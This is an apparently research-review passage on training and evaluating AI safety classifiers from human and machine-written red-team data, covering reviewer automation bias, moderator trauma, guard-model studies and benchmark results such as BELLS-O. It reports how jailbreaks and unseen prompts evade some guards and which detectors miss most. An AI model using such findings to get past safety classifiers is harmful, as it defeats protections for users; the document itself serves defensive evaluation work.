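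People who review a model's labels tend to adopt them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations on subjects such as vaccination. Working alone, a majority of the workers chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, even when the screen identified them as AI-generated.

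GPT-4's suggestions didn't save the workers time but made them more confident. The suggestions also made the labels look more reliable than they were. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when measured against the labels that people had reviewed with its help. A developer who tested a judge model this way would greatly overestimate its performance.

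The task had no certain right answers, so the experiment doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts may be harder to influence than crowdworkers. But the workers did as well as before on check questions with clear answers, which suggests that they deferred on the doubtful cases, the kind that exception review sends to people.

One remedy is to hide the model's label until the reviewer has chosen one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that did this, and in several instances the model then identified something the annotators had missed. *Double Triangle Annotation* instead shows people two conflicting answers, so they can't simply accept the machine's suggestion. A developer can also plant mislabeled examples and count how many the reviewers correct.

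### Mistakes that models share

Exception review depends on at least one model noticing a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are more accurate, come from the same developer or use the same architecture, which would favour choosing judge models from different developers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested judge models on several human-preference datasets, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

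A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built for such decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised models.

The generator and the judge in SESG can also share mistakes because both work from the blue team's description. If the description of gambling omitted sports betting, the generator might write requests for betting tips as harmless examples and the judge might approve them. Someone who didn't write the description would catch this kind of mistake by reading 300 random examples. That would take about two and a half hours, more than doubling the human work in a round, but the process would still be far quicker than the manual route.

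### Categories that drift

A category can also change gradually without anyone deciding to change it. Ming and colleagues have their models vary the gambling examples, such as by replacing one card game with another. A later batch might include raffles or share trading, and the classifier would learn a broader ban than the blue team intended. SESG limits this by reusing the same judging rules whenever a threat recurs. That keeps the boundary stable, but it also keeps an outdated rule in place until someone changes it.

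The deployment test could miss a gradual decline. It compares each new classifier only with the previous one and allows a drop of up to five points on an earlier threat. A score could fall by four points in each of five rounds, from 98 to 78, without failing the test. No such decline occurred in Sangfor's six rounds. A developer could guard against one by also comparing each release with the best score so far, and by having people regularly relabel a sample of recent traffic under the current policy.

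### The strain on reviewers

More human review means more people read harmful material. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied content moderators for online platforms. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42.1% and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. In the US part of the study, which had only 45 participants, interviewers rated moderators' trauma symptoms as much more severe than those of data labellers and technical support staff.

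Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Just under a quarter had moderate to severe distress. On a 40-point scale, those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. This suggests that avoiding daily exposure matters most. The survey can't show cause and effect, but it supports a system like SESG, where 15 threats in two months would mean about two confirmations a week. Ming and colleagues didn't measure how much harmful material the blue team reads or how it affects them.

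*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the outsourcing company TaskUs, is more reassuring. It followed 311 TaskUs moderators who took part in the company's resilience programme, and their trauma-related stress didn't rise significantly over about a year. However, the study had no comparison group, and only 131 moderators completed the third survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 already had higher stress at the second survey (22.3 against 20.4 on a scale from 10 to 50), so the people who were struggling most may have been the most likely to drop out of the study.

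This evidence may not transfer directly to red-team data, which are often text. The practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed found images and videos especially distressing. But companies can blur disturbing images for moderators, a practice that Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) examine in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. Blurring wouldn't work for text, because a reviewer has to read it to label it. Red-teamers may also face a strain that moderators don't. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that imitating malicious people and drawing out harmful answers can itself damage mental health.

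Radharapu and colleagues cited this exposure as one reason to automate red-teaming. Automation doesn't remove it entirely, because someone has to label harmful material to train the tools. One of the testers in China called this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. Exception review can also make each hour of work harder, because reviewers see only the disturbing or ambiguous cases.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automating red teaming to protect the people who do it can take away their ability to supervise it. According to the paper, this happened in content moderation, where companies replaced moderators' judgement instead of improving their working conditions. The paper suggests having machines flag obvious violations and people handle the cases that need expertise.

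Working conditions matter as well as the amount of exposure. Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellbeing, and they recommend limits on daily exposure and a supportive team. Most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered red-teamers no formal psychological support. A developer that cuts human work from dozens of hours per threat to a few can afford to provide that support, and can share the remaining hours among several reviewers so that nobody reads harmful material every day.

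## Do classifiers trained on this data perform better?

Developers pay experts to define categories, write seeds and check labels because they hope to train a better classifier. It is hard to tell whether this works. Several teams have trained guard models on machine-written data that started from human material, but they changed several things at once in their comparisons, so their results don't isolate the effect of the experts' work.

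### A fair test

A fair test would take one base model and one written policy, and train three copies of the model on different data:

- Human only: people write and label every example.
- Machine only: a model receives the policy, drafts its own subcategories, and writes and labels every example.
- Hybrid: experts supply the taxonomy and seeds, a model writes the examples, and people check some of them.

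All three classifiers would then be tested on requests written by people who had no part in making the training data. Experts would label those requests under the shared policy, so that a classifier doesn't score lower just for following different rules.

The three copies also need the same budget, which could mean the same number of examples or the same amount of money. At the prices quoted earlier, $1,500 buys 800 to 1,000 crowdworker attacks or three million machine-written items, not counting the cost of checking labels. Comparing equal numbers of examples shows which examples are better, but a developer choosing a method needs a comparison at equal spending, which could easily give a different answer.

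The closest published experiment concerns fact-checking and question answering. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) describes training models on a fixed number of examples while raising the machine-written share. On every dataset, purely synthetic data did worse than the same amount of human data. Performance also declined on test data from other sources, so the advantage of human examples did not come only from matching the style of the test set. But replacing only 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. If guard models behave the same way, a small amount of human writing would be worth including, but safety policies are harder to apply than most fact-checking rules, so the experiment needs to be repeated on them.

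### Why provoking failures isn't enough

Many papers judge red-team data by how often the prompts make a chatbot fail. This is a reasonable way to judge a test but a poor way to judge training data, because it ignores variety. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts in set A provoke a failure, all with the same trick, while 100 of the 1,000 in set B do so in 50 different ways. Set A has four times the failure rate, but a classifier would learn about more kinds of attack from set B. Perez and colleagues got something like set A when they rewarded their question-writing model for provoking failures.

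A failure rate also doesn't account for the harmless examples a classifier needs, and it depends on the judge. A language model that rated the answers found over three times as many failures for NodeSyn's self-harm queries as for the generic synthetic queries. But one of Rashid and colleagues' anonymous guard models, which judged the queries and answers together, flagged 4.21% for NodeSyn and 4.16% for the generic set. They didn't train a classifier on either set, so nobody knows which would produce a better one.

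### Three training studies

Three studies trained guard models: *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025), *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues at Capital One, 2025) and *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong at JPMorgan Chase, 2026).

| Study | Human only | Machine only | Hybrid | Human part isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
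| Ilin and colleagues | Partly: public datasets, some of them machine-generated | No | Yes | No |
| Rad and colleagues | Partly: benchmark examples, a quarter as many as in the hybrid set | No | Yes | No |
| Lakara and colleagues | No | No | Yes: real harmless queries, machine-written harmful ones | No |

The larger projects described earlier don't answer this question. The experiments on Constitutional Classifiers and SESG varied which synthetic examples went into training, and HaloGuard's developers published no comparison of this kind.

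### A million variations on human seeds

At Apple, experts defined the risk categories and human red-teamers wrote seed examples, including borderline cases. The team also took seeds from public datasets. Language models then produced a million variations, half harmful and half harmless, and the team trained a small classifier with 300 million parameters. The table shows its F1 on four test sets. For the last row, the researchers removed suspect examples from the original data without adding any.

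| Training data | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 augmented examples | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 1 million augmented examples | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Original, cleaned | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.988 | 0.867 |

Adding the million examples raised F1 by 1.5 to 6 points on all four sets, but cleaning the data raised it at least as much on each. Ilin and colleagues cleaned the data by training the classifier in a way that separates its errors into groups, then dropping the examples in the group with the largest errors, which probably contained many wrong labels.

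Cleaning looks less effective on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. On ToxicChat, precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.565 with the million examples and 0.434 with the cleaned data, slightly below the original 0.442. HarmBench is also a weak test here because it contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The team next tried adversarial training. They found examples that the classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence, discarded the worst fifth as likely mistakes, and trained a generator on the harder of the rest. They then trained the classifier on 10,000 new examples produced by the generator. F1 rose by two to four points on three of the test sets but fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. Average precision on ToxicChat rose from 0.737 to 0.783, so the classifier ranked requests by risk better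 than before, and a different threshold might have recovered the lost F1.

Rewarding the generator for examples that confused the classifier made the classifier perform worse. After two rounds, its F1 on ToxicChat was 0.470 and its average precision was 0.694. The generator had learned to write safe text when asked for unsafe text, and the reverse, because wrongly labeled examples confuse a classifier. The researchers noticed this only by reading the examples, which is some evidence for human checking, though they didn't measure how much correcting the fault would have helped.

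None of these comparisons removes the human seeds. To isolate the seeds' effect, the team would have had to generate another million examples from category names alone.

### GRAID: expanding scarce examples

Rad and colleagues started with 600 examples per category from each of two benchmarks, BeaverTails and WildGuard. They trained a language model to write new text close in meaning to a given example, and used it to double the data. Another model then rewrote the examples in new styles. An automated check sent a rewrite back with feedback if it was too close to the original, no longer fitted the category or ignored the instructions. The team added 1,200 accepted rewrites per category, bringing each category to 2,400 examples.

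To measure the value of the check, they also built a training set of the same size from unchecked rewrites. The table gives the average F1 for two classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa.

| Benchmark and classifier | 600 originals | With 600 close variations | With 1,200 checked rewrites too | With 1,200 unchecked rewrites instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
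| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Synthetic data clearly helped when there were only 600 originals, and about 70% of the gain came from the first 600 additions. The 1,200 unchecked rewrites improved one classifier, made no difference to two and harmed the fourth, so doubling the data helped little without quality control. Checking added one to five points, but a model did it, so this result doesn't show that human checkers are needed.

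The full set has four times as many examples as the original one, so some of the gain may come from quantity alone, and 2,400 original examples per category might have done even better. The researchers drew their 600 original examples per category from larger collections, so they could probably have tested this for at least some categories. The main results also don't include a false-positive rate. On WildGuard, accuracy rose by only two points, much less than F1, which suggests the improvement was mostly in the rarer categories.

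### The gap between synthetic and real requests

Synthetic requests may be tidier or more explicit than real ones, and their mix of subjects may be wrong even if each request looks authentic. GRAID's evaluation measures neither difference, because the test examples come from the same two benchmarks as the original examples.

Ilin and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by filtering the synthetic data. They compared the embedding of each synthetic example with those of real examples from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, and kept only the synthetic examples with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Training on the filtered set raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77, a much larger gain than any amount of unfiltered data produced.

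ToxicChat supplied the seeds, the filter's examples and the test data, so this result shows only that the filter adapts a classifier to one known source of traffic. The filter could make the classifier worse at recognising new threats, because it discards requests that are unlike any seen before, which SESG's novelty score is designed to find.

Lakara and colleagues measure the gap between real and synthetic queries by testing whether a model can tell them apart. A generator writes harmful queries based on real harmless queries and a description of what the guard should block. A second model, the discriminator, receives one real and one synthetic query, predicts which is which and explains why. A third model uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions so that the next batch is harder to distinguish from real queries. The process stops when further changes no longer help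 or after a set number of rounds.

The team built two guards for JPMorgan's own products. One detects prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions), and the other detects off-topic questions. They compared training data from the full process with data from a single pass through the generator. All the test queries were real and labelled by people.

| Guard | Test queries | F1, single pass | F1, full process |
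|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 467 safe, 114 unsafe | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Off-topic | 154 safe, 46 unsafe | 0.45 | 0.66 |

These F1 scores give the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. A guard that flagged nothing would score 0.44 on the off-topic test, so the classifier learned almost nothing from the single-pass data. Judging from the published scores, it caught one or two of the 46 off-topic questions. With data from the full process it caught about 22, but it also wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 legitimate questions. This is an improvement, but the classifier is still not a reliable filter. The detection rate of 48% also has a margin of error of about 14 points, because the test had only 46 off-topic questions.

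Realism may have mattered so much because every harmless training example was a real query and every harmful one was synthetic, so a classifier could get the training labels right by recognising machine-written text. That shortcut fails on unsafe queries from real people. Making synthetic queries harder to tell from real ones weakens it, and so would adding synthetic harmless queries, which the team didn't try. HaloGuard's developers created a similar problem when they translated only their harmful examples.

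Both versions of the data used the same real queries and the same description from the product's owners, so the experiment compares two ways of generating text but doesn't measure the value of the human material. Even if each generated query is convincing, the mix may be wrong, because the generator could imitate one kind of attack perfectly and miss another that is just as common.

### When the test shares the taxonomy

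Testing a classifier on a held-back part of its synthetic dataset inflates its score, because the test examples share the training set's taxonomy and blind spots. Suppose a taxonomy covers 80% of the harmful requests that users send. A hybrid classifier catches 95% of the held-back synthetic examples, 85% of real requests in the listed categories and 30% of those outside them. In use, it catches 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74% of harmful requests. A classifier trained on human-written examples might catch only 88% of the synthetic test examples, but 80% of the listed requests and 60% of the others, or 76% overall. Choosing by test score would therefore select the worse classifier. The test labels can also share the training labels' errors, so a classifier that repeats a mistake in interpreting the policy gets credit for it. The effect can be substantial. BARRED's classifier for health advice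 scored ten points higher on synthetic items than on human ones.

Classifiers can also become too familiar with public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for the detector protectai-v2, from an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen examples.

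Familiarity with the public prompts is only one possible cause of the difference in scores. The 145 new prompts hid their harmful purpose in a context, whereas the public ones were openly harmful, so the new prompts were also harder to detect. An F1 of zero may also mean that the detector was built for a different kind of attack. A cleaner comparison would match old and new prompts for difficulty.

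### BELLS-O: a check from outside

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and worked for none of those developers. Some of the systems are guard models, and others are general language models asked whether a text is harmful. Using an earlier version of the benchmark, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that general models largely outperformed specialised products.

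The new results depend on the task. On 1,400 plain requests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but it took almost four times as long. Lakera Guard caught 89.6% of the harmful requests but flagged 20.3% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18.3% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones.

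On jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past safeguards, the general models did better. Lakera Guard caught the most, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same disguises. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors react to an attack's form, not its intent, the kind of shortcut that paired counterfactuals are meant to prevent.

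The low false-positive rates on plain requests should be read with some caution. The benchmark leaves out borderline content, so its 300 harmless prompts are easy to recognise, and it includes no traffic from live products.

It also relies on the hybrid method. People wrote 300 of the 1,100 harmful requests, and another 420 came from existing datasets. For the remaining 380, a model sorted the hand-written prompts into subtypes and wrote new ones, another model filtered them, and the researchers approved the final selection. On average, the systems found the synthetic requests only slightly easier than the other two groups combined, with a median gap of 2.8 points. But the gap is much wider when the synthetic requests are compared with the hand-written ones alone:

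| Harmful requests caught (%) | Hand-written | Existing datasets | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 80.6 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 94.7 |

For these five systems, the model's expansions were 8 to 36 points easier to catch than the prompts people wrote. Part of the difference may come from the mix of subjects, since nobody wrote prompts about harm to minors by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the filtering, so it may have favoured requests it could easily recognise as harmful. Still, the pattern suggests that a model's variations are less difficult than their seeds. The existing datasets were easier too, perhaps because developers had trained on them.

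Synthetic requests can also be easier to detect for models related to the one that wrote them. In an early run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful requests, a suspiciously high share because a Mistral model had written the synthetic ones. After the team paraphrased those 380 requests, the score fell to 94%. Nothing else changed, so the detection rate on the synthetic requests alone fell by roughly nine points.

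BELLS-O reveals little about the effect of training data, because the systems it tests also differ in base model, size, policy and settings. A single setting can matter more than the data. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B catches 94.9% if its "controversial" verdicts count as harmful and 82.3% if they don't. The most informative comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which caught 61.9%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a version of the same model with further training for safety classification, which caught 89.0%. However, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on a fifth of the requests. Safety training evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't show whether people or models should write the examples. Testing three classifiers that differ only in their training data on the benchmark's hand-written prompts could help to answer that.
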